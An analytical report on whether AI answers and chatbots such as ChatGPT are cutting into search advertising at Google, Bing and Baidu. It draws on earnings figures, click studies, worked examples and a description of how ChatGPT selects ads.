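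**ChatGPT.** If advertisers had moved their spending to ChatGPT, Google's auctions should have had fewer or lower bids, which should have hurt prices more than clicks. The sums are also too small to explain the shortfall. OpenAI's announced annual run rate of $3 billion, based on a single unusually busy day after the quarter had ended, equals $750 million a quarter. Even if ChatGPT had earned that much between July and September, all of it at Google's expense, the total would be less than the smaller estimate of the shortfall.

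Lost users are harder to rule out as an explanation, because Google's total queries could grow even as it lost valuable searches. Suppose Google has 1,000 queries, of which 200 carry ads. People move 20 of those 200 to ChatGPT, then ask 150 follow-up questions in AI Mode that carry no ads. Google's total queries would rise by 13%, while the number that carry ads would fall by 10%. Distinguishing this from an effect of AI Mode alone would require a count of commercial queries, which Google doesn't publish.

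Revenue growth is a poor substitute for such a count, though some investors have used it as one. After search revenue grew by 15% in the third quarter of 2025, Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust wrote that Google's search losses to ChatGPT "have moderated", according to Infinity Compliance's *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’*. But better ads or a weaker dollar can raise revenue while users keep leaving, and a bad quarter doesn't show that they have started leaving faster.

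**Weaker demand for ads** may explain the slowdown in search. YouTube's ad growth slowed at almost the same time, which neither AI Mode nor ChatGPT obviously explains. It fell from 13% in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) to 9% in the third, and that four-point drop is close to the five points that search lost. The football World Cup brought YouTube a large audience, but it is unlikely to have caused the drop, because it ran from 11 June to 19 July and so fell about equally in both quarters.

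Some of the slowdown may therefore come from something that affects all of Google's advertising, such as exchange rates, comparison with a strong quarter a year earlier, or more cautious advertisers. A general US downturn is an unlikely cause, because early figures suggested that the economy grew faster over the summer than economists had expected. But YouTube has its own rivals, and the two businesses could have slowed together for one quarter by coincidence.

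These explanations could all be true. Most plausibly, comparison with a strong 2025 made the slowdown look worse than it was, and fewer paid clicks per query caused the rest. Google's statement makes AI Mode the best-supported cause of the drop in clicks, while ChatGPT could account for anywhere from none of it to a large part.

### The worst day in Alphabet's history

Alphabet reported these results after the stock market closed on 28 October 2026. The next day its Class A shares fell by 12.6% to $283.82, their largest one-day fall since they began trading in 2004. According to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, the fall erased $482 billion of market value, almost two years of Google's search revenue at its current rate. Only Nvidia has lost more in one day ($593 billion in January 2025).

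Many people thought the fall in Alphabet's stock reflected investors' judgment of its search business. David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, said investors wanted search growth to speed up rather than slow down because the market was afraid of AI eating into Google's main business (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*).

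Three academics gave Marketplace different views of the fall in Alphabet's stock (*Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today*, 2026). Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University stressed that Google now faces competitors with good products, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington thought Google was cannibalizing its own business because otherwise someone else would. Tom Davenport of Babson College called the fall an overreaction and expected Google to work out how to make money from its AI products, as it had from earlier ones. The published revenue figures fit both Smith's account of users being diverted to competitors and Shah's account of cannibalization.

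But investors had other reasons to sell. Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, up from $35.7 billion in the first, mostly to build and equip data centres for AI. Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell from $10.1 billion in the first quarter to minus $9 billion in the third. The company plans to spend up to $205 billion this year and more in 2027. Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) tied the fall in the share price to weak growth and doubts about whether this spending would pay off. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, emphasised the spending.

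Alphabet's total revenue missed analysts' average forecast by only 0.3%, because its cloud business had more than doubled. Profit was $2.12 per share, much further below its forecast of about $3.01, and losses on investments in other companies accounted for 55 cents of that gap. Search, spending and profit all disappointed investors on the same evening, so it's impossible to tell from the share price how much of the $482 billion to attribute to each.

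The two worries are also linked, because search advertising helps pay for the data centres and slower growth in search makes the same spending plan riskier. An investor could sell shares for that reason without believing that ChatGPT had taken business from Google. Investors can also be wrong about search, as they were after Cue's testimony.

Google appeared to remain committed to AI Mode, and extended ads in it to ten more countries in the week of 30 October. On that day, a user reported that the AI Mode button had vanished from one browser session, and some news sites linked this to the share price. Rijo found no other reports of the button disappearing.

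### Has search lost share while growing?

Whether growth of 12% is strong or weak depends on what it is compared with, such as growth in the rest of the advertising market. The simplest benchmark is search's own past growth, but this can suggest either a large loss or a gain since ChatGPT appeared, depending on the years chosen. Google's search revenue grew by an average of 18% a year between 2019 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic boom. Had that rate continued, revenue would have reached $269 billion in 2025, which is $44 billion more than Google earned. Had revenue instead kept growing at its 2022 rate of 9%, it would have reached $211 billion, which is $14 billion less than Google earned.

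Other companies that sell online ads are a better comparison, because they operate in the same economy and sell to many of the same advertisers. Amazon and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both report advertising revenue separately.

| Advertising revenue | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search and other | $162 billion | $225 billion | 38% |
| Meta | $114 billion | $196 billion | 73% |
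| Amazon | $38 billion | $69 billion | 82% |

Google's search revenue grew between 2022 and 2025, but it fell from 52% to 46% of the combined total for Google search and its largest rivals, Meta's and Amazon's advertising. To keep its share, Google search would have needed another $29 billion in 2025. It lost share that year even though its growth was speeding up. Search revenue rose by 13%, while Meta's and Amazon's advertising revenue each rose by about 22%.

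That $29 billion is not an estimate of what assistants cost Google. ChatGPT sold no ads in those years, so advertisers couldn't have moved money to it. They could have moved money to Meta because searchers had left for ChatGPT, but Meta's and Amazon's growth has simpler explanations. Meta's advertising revenue fell slightly in 2022, after Apple made it harder to track iPhone users, and some of its later growth was a recovery. Amazon's advertising was already growing faster than Google's search business before ChatGPT existed.

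Search looks steadier when compared with the whole digital advertising market. It received 40.2% of US digital advertising revenue in 2022 and 39.8% in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a US trade association. These figures include every company's search ads but cover only the US, so they don't contradict Google's loss of ground to Meta and Amazon. Smaller publishers lost ground too. For example, Google's revenue from ads on other companies' websites and apps fell by 4% in the first quarter of 2026, while its search revenue grew by 19%.

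Google's search revenue rose 16% in the first nine months of 2026, to $187 billion from the $161.5 billion that Alphabet (2025) reported for the same months of 2025. Amazon is still gaining share of search advertising, as WPP Media's forecast of a shrinking share for Google indicates. But Google's search revenue grew faster, even in the third quarter, when it rose 12%, than the 8.9% that WPP Media expected for all advertising worldwide in 2026.

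## Do AI answers inside Google earn less than the results they replace?

Google says that AI Overviews earn about as much as ordinary search results, but that AI Mode currently earns less. An AI Overview sits on a page that still has room for the usual ads, while AI Mode replaces the whole page with a conversation. Google hasn't disclosed how much less AI Mode earns. Lower earnings per query wouldn't prove that Google has lost revenue, because many people may be asking AI Mode questions they would never have typed into the search box.

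### Where the ads go

Google can place ads above, below or inside an AI Overview. Ads above it keep their old position, but people see ads below it only if they scroll past an answer that may already have satisfied them.

Ads inside AI Overviews could earn money from searches that used to earn nothing. Someone who searches for "how to make a dark kitchen brighter" hasn't named a product. But if the summary recommends under-cabinet lights, Google can show an ad for them, because it chooses these ads using both the query and the answer. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Google's Philipp Schindler said that queries that are "not fully commercial" could still have a commercial side. AI Overviews could therefore increase the share of queries with ads while reducing the number of clicks on each ad.

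Ads are harder to place in AI Mode because the user reads a reply instead of a list of links. Its queries are also harder to match with keywords. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that they are much longer than ordinary searches, and that roughly one in five includes voice, an image or a document. Google is responding by letting its own AI do more of the matching. Schindler said that AI Max, a set of features that advertisers can turn on in their search campaigns to reach more searches, had opened up "billions of net new queries" in the third quarter of 2025.

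Google introduced the AI answers well before most of the ads.

| Date | AI answers | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI Overviews open to US users | |
| October 2024 | | Ads start in AI Overviews |
| May 2025 | AI Mode opens to all US users | |
| October 2025 | AI Mode is available worldwide in 40 languages | Google is testing ads in AI Mode |
| December 2025 | Phone users can move from an AI Overview into AI Mode, as a test | AI Overview ads reach 11 more countries |
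| April 2026 | | Google is testing discounts and retailer listings in AI Mode |
| May 2026 | | Google announces ads that answer users' questions |
| October 2026 | | AI Mode ads start outside the US, and ads in longer conversations expand within it |

The discounts are part of a pilot called Direct Offers. By April 2026, Gap, L'Oréal and Chewy had signed up to test it, according to Alphabet. The retailer format shows shops that sell a product AI Mode has already recommended. This may suit advertisers better than an unrelated ad below the answer, because the user has already seen a reason to want the product.

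Google's October expansion took AI Mode ads abroad for the first time, according to *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Google also expanded "multi-turn" ads in the US, which can appear as a conversation continues. Someone who first asks how to brighten a dark kitchen and later compares two lamps gives Google several chances to show an ad, and the last is likely to be the most valuable.

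AI Mode had therefore been available worldwide for about a year before Google began selling ads in it outside the US. This delay could explain much of the gap in earnings. Suppose that half of AI Mode queries come from the US and earn 80% as much as ordinary searches, while the other half come from countries where AI Mode has no ads and earn nothing. If ordinary searches earn the same everywhere, AI Mode would earn only 40% as much per query as ordinary search overall, despite earning 80% as much where it has ads.

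### What Google has said about earnings

In October 2025, a JP Morgan analyst asked Schindler what happened to clicks per query, conversion rates and prices when Google showed AI answers. Schindler gave none of the three and repeated an earlier statement that, with ads below and within AI Overviews, Google saw "monetization at approximately the same rate". When another analyst asked how the revenue compared with the extra cost of producing the answers, he repeated the statement, this time including ads above the summary.

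Schindler didn't say what Google was comparing. The most useful test would hide AI Overviews from a random group of users and compare revenue from the same kinds of searches. Google could run such a test, but he didn't describe one. The rate could also stay the same while clicks fell, if prices rose or more searches carried ads. Still, AI Overviews had more than two billion users by then, and search revenue was growing by 15%. That growth would have been hard to explain if Google were losing a lot of revenue on each search with a summary.

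On the same call, however, Schindler said that Google was testing ads in AI Mode and that it was "really too early to tell" how they performed. Some of the early confidence about AI answers therefore rested on a statement that did not cover AI Mode.

A year later, search revenue growth had slowed to 12%, and Schindler named AI Mode's lower earnings as one of the reasons. 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a summary of the call, lists the others as exchange rates and changes in some industries' ad spending. This does not contradict the claim about AI Overviews. Baidu has had a similar experience with AI answers in its search engine.

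The older claim, from October 2025, may nevertheless be out of date, because Google made it before testing a direct route from AI Overviews to AI Mode. In July 2026 Pichai described the two products as "one seamless search experience". Someone who reads an AI Overview might now ask a follow-up question in AI Mode instead of scrolling down to an ad. The overview would have led to the lost click, but Google could report the result as low earnings in AI Mode.

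### When a lower average means lower revenue

An example with invented numbers shows how AI Mode could affect Google's average revenue per query. Suppose an ordinary search earns 6 cents on average, an AI Mode query earns 40% as much, or 2.4 cents, and AI Mode's share of 1,000 queries rises from 5% to 15%.

| | Ordinary searches | AI Mode queries | Revenue | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
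| Before | 950 | 50 | $58.20 | 5.82 cents |
| After | 850 | 150 | $54.60 | 5.46 cents |

Revenue per query falls by about 6% even though neither kind of query earns less than before, which statisticians call a mix effect. Actual search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, leaving it about 4% lower than if it had grown by 17% again. With these invented earnings, AI Mode could cause a shortfall of that size by taking another 7% of all queries from ordinary search. If the strong quarter a year earlier explains about half of the shortfall, a shift of 3% to 4% of queries would account for the rest.

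But the table is based on the assumption that people would otherwise have used ordinary Google search for the 100 extra questions. If they would have asked ChatGPT instead, Google would have lost those searches anyway. Without the growth in AI Mode, it would have had 850 ordinary searches and 50 AI Mode queries, and earned $52.20.

| What people would have done with the 100 questions | Google's revenue without them in AI Mode | With them in AI Mode | Difference |
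|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google as usual | $58.20 | $54.60 | −$3.60 |
| Asked ChatGPT | $52.20 | $54.60 | +$2.40 |
| Not asked at all | $58.20 | $60.60 | +$2.40 |

The first two rows would look identical in Alphabet's accounts, with revenue falling from $58.20 to $54.60. In the first, AI Mode caused the fall. In the second, revenue would have fallen further if AI Mode hadn't kept some users from leaving for ChatGPT. In the third, revenue per query falls by about 5% even though total revenue rises by 4%.

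The real mixture probably includes all three. AI Mode reduces Google's revenue overall only if

share of AI Mode queries that replace ordinary searches > revenue per AI Mode query ÷ revenue per replaced search

If an AI Mode query earns 40% as much as an ordinary search, Google breaks even when 40 of every 100 AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches. At 6 cents per ordinary search, it loses $2.40 from the 40 replaced searches and earns $2.40 from the 100 AI Mode queries, at 2.4 cents each.

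TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) quotes Schindler as saying that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people wouldn't otherwise have made them on Google. If so, fewer than half of AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches, and AI Mode would have reduced revenue only if it earned less than half as much per query as the searches it replaces.

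That inference depends on what Schindler meant. An analyst had asked why revenue growth was slowing while query growth sped up, and AI Mode could help explain the widening gap without reducing revenue. Schindler also didn't explain how Google decides which queries are incremental. Suppose someone who would have made one search worth 6 cents instead asks four questions in AI Mode, each worth 1.5 cents. Three of the four are incremental and AI Mode earns a quarter as much per query, but Google still earns 6 cents from that person. Revenue per conversation would be a better measure, but Google doesn't publish it.

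Whether AI Mode lowers revenue also depends on how much the replaced searches earned. Schindler said that many AI Mode queries come from people who are still exploring, a stage at which ads are scarce. If the searches they replace earned 1 cent each instead of the 6-cent average, then 2.4 cents in AI Mode would be an improvement. Google could lose revenue if people start using AI Mode for searches closer to a purchase, such as flights and car insurance, before it shows enough ads on them. Pichai said in October that commercial queries were growing as well as queries overall, which suggests that these searches hadn't been leaving Google in large numbers. But he gave no growth rate, and a commercial question in AI Mode may still earn less than the same question in ordinary search.

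AI answers also cost more to produce than a list of links, so equal revenue would mean lower profit. But Pichai said in April 2026 that Google had cut the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to its Gemini 3 model. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue at Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, grew by 16% and operating income grew by 24%. The division's profit margin therefore rose while AI answers were spreading, although many other products and costs affect that margin.

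### Do people click less?

People click less on unpaid links when Google shows an AI summary. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) covers 68,879 Google searches made by 900 US adults in March 2025, of which 18% produced a summary.

| What people did | Summary on the page | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
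| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | |
| Stopped browsing after the search | 26% | 16% |

The summary may not account for the whole difference, because Pew compared different searches, not the same search with and without a summary. Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not click on anything either way.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) come closer to showing cause and effect in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. AI Overviews reached English-language searches before those in many other languages, so they compared visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, across 161,382 pairs. A burst of interest in a footballer should raise traffic in several languages, so the comparison removes much of the variation in what people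 want to read. English articles lost about 15% of their daily traffic. The loss was larger for articles on culture than for those on science and technology, perhaps because a short summary more often answers a question about a film than one about a theorem.

The 15% fall covers all visits to an article, including those from searches without a summary and from people who didn't use Google. The fall in visits from searches that did show a summary must therefore have been larger. The comparison could still be misleading if English speakers were moving to ChatGPT faster than readers of the other languages.

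Neither result shows that Google lost money. Google earns nothing when someone clicks through to Wikipedia, and a search for the plot of a film probably had no ads. A summary could even bring ads more clicks by pushing unpaid results further down the page. Someone who wants to buy a lamp still has to find a shop, and an ad may now be the first link to one.

The most alarming figures on paid clicks come from *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2025) by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which tracked 3,119 informational queries for 42 organisations from June 2024 to September 2025. The share of ad views that led to a click fell from 19.7% to 6.34% where an AI Overview appeared. If that were typical, the price per click would have had to triple for AI Overviews to earn at the same rate as ordinary results.

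Seer's result probably isn't typical. Seer chose informational queries, which bring Google little of its revenue, and its clients aren't a random sample of advertisers. The set of queries that trigger a summary also changed as Google expanded the feature. Unpaid click rates fell by 41% even on queries without a summary, so something else was also reducing clicks. Seer's figures are a good reason to doubt that ads do equally well beside every AI Overview, but they aren't reliable for estimating what Google has lost.

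Google's own totals are less dramatic. Rijo reports that paid clicks rose 8% and the cost per click 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter that alarmed investors. Both had risen 7% a year earlier, when AI Mode was much less widely used. The 13% growth in clicks in the second quarter of 2026 may have been unusual, in which case the slowdown that followed is weaker evidence against AI Mode than it first appears. However, Google also says that queries grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, so clicks per query did worse than the totals suggest.

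There is very little evidence on ads within AI Mode itself. Abu-Fadel reports Schindler's statement that people click on sponsored product listings there about as often as on unpaid ones. Google didn't say how often people click on the unpaid listings, so the sponsored ones could still get far fewer clicks than the ads on an ordinary results page. In Pew's data, people clicked on a source in an AI Overview in only 1% of searches that had one, though shopping listings should get more clicks than cited sources.

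### The comparison with mobile search

Pichai compared the change to AI search with the move to phones more than a decade ago. He said in October that Google focused first on making a good product and later on earning money from it.

Investors had similar worries in 2012. For the third quarter of that year, Google reported that paid clicks had grown by 33% but the average cost per click had fallen by 15%. Its shares dropped 8% that day. Phones were one of the main suspected causes, along with exchange rates and growth in countries where ads were cheaper. Phone screens had room for fewer ads, and people found it awkward to fill in order forms on them, so a click from a phone was worth less to a shop.

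Phones became better for shopping, and shops improved their mobile sites. Google also changed how it sold ads in 2013, when it introduced "enhanced campaigns". These combined computers and phones in a single campaign by default, so advertisers who had never set up mobile ads began bidding for them. The lower value of mobile clicks slowed Google's growth for a while but did no lasting damage, and its total advertising revenue rose from $36.5 billion in 2011 to $67.4 billion in 2015.

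AI Max and Performance Max could likewise bring advertisers to AI Mode who wouldn't have chosen it themselves. The lack of AI Mode ads outside the US was also easier to fix than small screens. Both are reasons to expect the earnings gap to narrow.

But Google had a different problem in 2012, when it was getting many more clicks at lower prices and could raise those prices by making each click more useful to advertisers. In 2026 prices are still rising, but clicks appear to be growing more slowly than queries. To fix that, Google has to persuade people to click on ads after they have read an answer, or show them more ads in the conversation. Showing more ads risks making AI Mode worse than its rivals.

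Phones also gave people many new occasions to search, such as on a bus or in a shop. People often use AI Mode on the same device and at the same moment as they would have used ordinary search, so an AI Mode query is more likely than a phone search was to replace a search that already earned money. People who disliked the ads on Google's mobile pages in 2012 had few good alternatives, but someone who finds too many ads in AI Mode can now ask ChatGPT instead.

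## What has happened to search advertising at Bing and Baidu?

Microsoft's search advertising revenue has grown by about a quarter since the company put an AI assistant into Bing in February 2023, while Google's has grown by half. Baidu, China's largest search engine, added AI content to most of its mobile results pages during 2025, and by 2026 its ad revenue was falling by about a fifth a year. AI answers with few ads probably caused some of that fall. But Baidu was also losing users while Chinese AI assistants were growing quickly, and its advertising was already weak in 2024.

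### Bing's head start

Microsoft added an assistant to Bing about 15 months before Google opened AI Overviews to US users, but few people switched to Bing. Its share hardly grew in 2023, and Rand Fishkin estimated that it had about 2% of search activity by October 2024, less than half of ChatGPT's share.

Bing has also lost ground to Google in revenue, although Microsoft's search advertising revenue rose from $13.88 billion in the year to June 2025 to $15.18 billion in the year to June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Microsoft's search and ad sales, now with LinkedIn, gain 10% to $6.6bn*).

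| Twelve months to | Microsoft search and news advertising | Google Search and other | Microsoft's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Just over $12 billion | $162 billion | 6.9% |
| June 2025 | $13.9 billion | $208 billion | 6.2% |
| June 2026 | $15.2 billion | $243 billion | 5.9% |

If Microsoft had kept pace with Google, it would have earned about $18 billion from advertising in the latest year. In 2023 it told investors that each point of market share was worth $2 billion, and by this measure it has since lost a point. The comparison is rough because both figures include some non-search ads, such as those on Microsoft's news site, MSN. Still, it counts against the idea that a search engine with a better AI product will quickly take advertising from Google.

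### How much of Bing's growth came from AI?

Microsoft usually highlights a more flattering number, growth after subtracting traffic acquisition costs, which are payments to partners such as websites that show Bing's ads. The table shows that rate for each quarter, from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, PPC Land's *Microsoft search ad growth drops to 10 as Azure tops 100 billion* and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

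| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | | +21% | +12% |
| April to June | | +21% | +10% |
| July to September | +18% | +16% | +12%, including LinkedIn |
| October to December | +21% | +10% | |

This measure can grow faster than advertisers' spending. Suppose advertisers spend $100 on Bing, of which $40 goes to partners and Microsoft keeps $60. If spending rises by 9% to $109 and payments to partners rise only to $42, Microsoft keeps $67, which is 12% more than before. Something like this happened in the year to June 2026, when total search revenue grew by 9% and the four quarterly growth rates for this measure averaged 12%.

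Exchange rates also account for part of the apparent recovery in Microsoft's search advertising in early 2026. Growth was 12%, but at constant exchange rates it was 9%, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft search ads bounce back to 12* (2026), and it was 9% again in the following quarter.

Microsoft doesn't report how much of its search growth comes from AI, so the best evidence is when the growth happened. Total search revenue grew by only about 6% a year between 2022 and the year to June 2025. Revenue excluding partner payments grew fastest in the second half of that period, then its growth rate halved within two quarters. This pattern suggests that the assistant wasn't the main cause, because growth should then have picked up in 2023 and continued as the assistant improved.

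A deal with another company would fit this pattern better. Suppose Bing earns $100 a quarter and a new partner's searches add $10. Year-over-year growth will be ten points higher for four quarters. After that, the partner's searches are in both years' figures and growth drops back, even though Microsoft still earns the extra money. Microsoft's growth stayed near 20% for four quarters before falling to 10%. But a single large improvement in how Bing matches ads to searches would have produced the same pattern.

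The Edge browser, which comes with Windows and uses Bing unless the user changes the setting, is another possible cause of the growth. Microsoft doesn't have to share revenue from Edge searches with an outside browser, so each extra one adds more to its preferred measure than a search it pays a partner for. AI's contribution to growth could therefore be anything from almost nothing to several percentage points a year.

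Growth in Bing's search advertising will be harder to track from now on. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft began combining search ad revenue with revenue from LinkedIn's ads and premium subscriptions, and as Rijo points out, it no longer publishes a growth rate for search ads alone. Combined revenue was $6.55 billion, up 10% from a year earlier, or 12% after partner payments. In three of the previous four quarters, combined revenue grew faster than the figure Microsoft had originally reported for search ads, so the latest 12% may overstate growth at Bing.

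Adding an assistant clearly didn't cause Bing's revenue to collapse, which is some evidence against the innovator's dilemma. But the dilemma posed little threat to a search engine as small as Bing.

Microsoft also benefits when ChatGPT does well. Its commercial arrangements with OpenAI brought in $10.0 billion in the September quarter, more than its search and advertising business did. Losing a search to ChatGPT therefore hurts Microsoft less than it hurts Google.

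### Baidu's shrinking ad revenue

Baidu relied much more on advertising than Microsoft did. In early 2025, online marketing, mainly ads in search results and in Baidu's feed of suggested articles, supplied 63% of the company's revenue outside its video service iQIYI. By the third quarter of 2026 that share had fallen to 48%. The table shows online marketing revenue in billions of yuan.

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
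|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 16.0 | 12.6 | −22% |
| April to June | about 16.2 | 13.1 | −19% |
| July to September | 15.3 | 11.9 | −22% |
| October to December | 15.1 | | |

The first-quarter figures and the late-2025 figure come from Baidu (2026). The second-quarter revenue and the 19% fall come from IANS's *China's Baidu revenue falls for fifth straight quarter in Q2* (2026), and imply revenue of about 16.2 billion yuan a year earlier. The third-quarter figures come from the Chinese newspaper 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). The latest quarter's 11.9 billion yuan is about $1.7 billion.

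Baidu was adding AI content to its search results at the same time. By October 2025, about 70% of its mobile results pages contained such content, according to Yicai's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. In its second-quarter results that year, Baidu (2025) said the AI transformation of search would give users a better experience, but linked it to "near-term pressure" on its online marketing.

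In November 2026, Baidu was still giving much the same explanation, that it was putting users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term revenue from it. 中国商报 presents this as the reason for a fall in one new kind of advertising, but the business commentator 快马财媒, in *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), applies it to Baidu's ads in general. 快马财媒 argues that a finished answer at the top of the page gives people less reason to click on the ads below. In an August headline, Caixin (财新网) also blamed AI search for the continuing drag on Baidu's advertising (*百度二季度收入同比降4% AI搜索持续拖累广告业务*, 2026).

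A shortage of ads believably explains the first few quarters of decline, but that explanation becomes less reassuring the longer the decline lasts. Baidu described the pressure as near-term in August 2025, but more than a year later its ad revenue was still falling by 22%.

### A change in the accounts

Baidu has also changed how it presents its advertising. When it published its quarterly results in February 2026, Baidu (2026) renamed its main division the "General Business" and divided it into an AI-powered business, a "legacy" business and everything else. The legacy part is mainly traditional ads, while the AI-powered part includes cloud computing and AI applications, but also "AI-native marketing services", such as AI agents and digital humans (computer-generated presenters) for advertisers. KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth* describes the company as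 wanting investors to see it less as a search and advertising business.

The new categories make Baidu's results easy to misread. Revenue from traditional ads fell by 29% in the first quarter of 2026, but total online marketing revenue fell by 22% because the newer services had grown. Those services also count towards the 53% of General Business revenue that Baidu attributed to AI in the third quarter. Without them, the AI share would have been about 43%. Baidu still publishes its online marketing total, which is the best figure for comparing years.

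Baidu's revenue from AI-native marketing quadrupled in 2025, from 2.4 billion to 9.8 billion yuan, and looked like it might replace the lost ads. But it fell from 2.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.4 billion a year later, while traditional advertising revenue fell from 12.5 billion to 9.4 billion. Some of the earlier growth may have come from advertisers moving money from Baidu's older ads to its newer ones, which would not have increased its total ad revenue.

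### The economy, AI answers or lost users?

Baidu's advertising was weak before AI spread through its results pages. The Standard's *Baidu's net income declines* quotes Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, on "the ongoing weakness in our online marketing business" in what appears to be the third quarter of 2024. A year later, Baidu's total revenue fell by 7.1%, its largest quarterly decline on record. Caixin's *Baidu Posts Record Revenue Decline as Ad Business Falters* (2025) attributed the fall to weak demand for ads. IANS blames the pressure on Baidu's ads on weak consumer spending in China and companies' smaller marketing budgets.

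A weak economy can explain why advertisers bid less, but not why people would stop opening a free search app. Some advertisers were also willing to spend on AI search. WPP Media estimates that 2026 spending on it is higher in China than in the US, although the China figure may include some of Baidu's sales.

Baidu's app had 679 million monthly users in December 2025, about the same as a year earlier, so the 18% fall in ad revenue in the third quarter of 2025 probably came almost entirely from earning less per user. This could have happened because AI answers carried few ads, because advertisers bid less, or because people kept using the app but started asking an assistant some of their questions.

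In 2026 the users began to leave.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketing revenue | 15.3 billion yuan | 11.9 billion yuan | −22% |
| Monthly app users in September | 708 million | 604 million | −15% |
| Revenue per app user | 21.6 yuan | 19.7 yuan | −9% |

If the 104 million lost users had each been worth the 2025 average of 21.6 yuan, losing them would have cost Baidu about 2.2 billion yuan, roughly two-thirds of the 3.4 billion yuan decline. This is probably an overestimate, because people who rarely used the app were the most likely to leave. But those who stayed may have searched less, which would appear in the table as lower revenue per user. The figures also exclude people who use Baidu in a web browser. The calculation shows only that lost users could explain a large part of the 2026 decline, though not the 2025 one.

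Some of the people who left Baidu's main app probably went to AI assistants. Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile that 快马财媒 cites. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao came next. Baidu's own assistant had 202 million monthly users in December 2025, but the company's main app still shrank.

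快马财媒 also thinks young people are searching on Xiaohongshu, a social app full of travel tips and product reviews. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, also has a search box. Neither is mainly an AI assistant, so losing searches to them would not support the argument about assistants. Monthly totals don't show where Baidu's users went, because one person can use several apps and Doubao could have grown without taking anyone from Baidu. Even if all 104 million had gone to Doubao, Baidu's advertisers may not have followed them.

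### How much does Baidu resemble Google?

Baidu is the clearest example so far of a large search engine losing ad revenue while it introduced AI answers. A 22% fall would cost Google about $49 billion of its 2025 search revenue. Baidu's revenue fell well before its monthly users did in 2025, so Google's investors should not be satisfied with steady user numbers. Google reported fast query growth but slower growth in ad clicks in late 2026, which is a much milder version of the same problem.

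But Google was quicker to sell ads in AI Overviews, and says the overviews earn about as much as ordinary results. AI Mode is closer to Baidu's approach, because Google expanded it worldwide well before expanding its ads. If AI Mode replaced a large share of ordinary searches before it had enough ads, Google's revenue could fall, as Baidu's has.

Google also started from a stronger position. Its search revenue was still growing in 2025, when Baidu was already describing its ad business as under pressure. Baidu seems to face a larger rival, relative to its own size, than Google does. Doubao has more than two-thirds as many monthly users as Baidu's app, whereas OpenAI puts ChatGPT's search volume at about a fifth of Google's, though these measures aren't equivalent.

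Baidu's AI technology may also be a handicap. In August 2026 its finance chief said it would work to bring its Ernie model back into the top tier, according to 财新网. Users who find Baidu's AI answers worse than Doubao's would have a reason to leave even if Baidu showed no ads.

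## How much advertising have assistants sold, and whose budgets paid for it?

ChatGPT's ads will probably bring OpenAI between $700 million and $900 million in 2026, their first year. That is about 0.3% of Google's annual search revenue, so the loss to Google would be tiny even if all of the money came from search budgets it would otherwise have received. Agencies describe much of the spending as experimental, but companies can pay for experiments out of their search budgets, so this doesn't show how much of the money Google lost.

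### How an ad reaches a ChatGPT user

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. Only logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans see them, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Go costs $8 a month (Digital Applied, 2026), and the more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18 or place them near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

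The ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, labelled as sponsored, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and a picture. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains how OpenAI's system chooses the ad. For example, someone might ask how to brighten a dark kitchen, then mention that the worktops are always in shadow.

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
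2. It searches an index for ads with a similar meaning. An ad for under-cabinet lights can match even though the user never typed those words.
3. A language model trained for this task interprets the conversation and nominates ads for the auction.
4. Further checks score each ad's relevance and the chance that the user will engage with it. Filters remove duplicates, ads that break a rule and ads whose campaign has run out of money.
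5. An auction picks the winner and sets the price. The language model has no say in either.
6. A last check drops the ad if it is inappropriate or has arrived too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to go with it.

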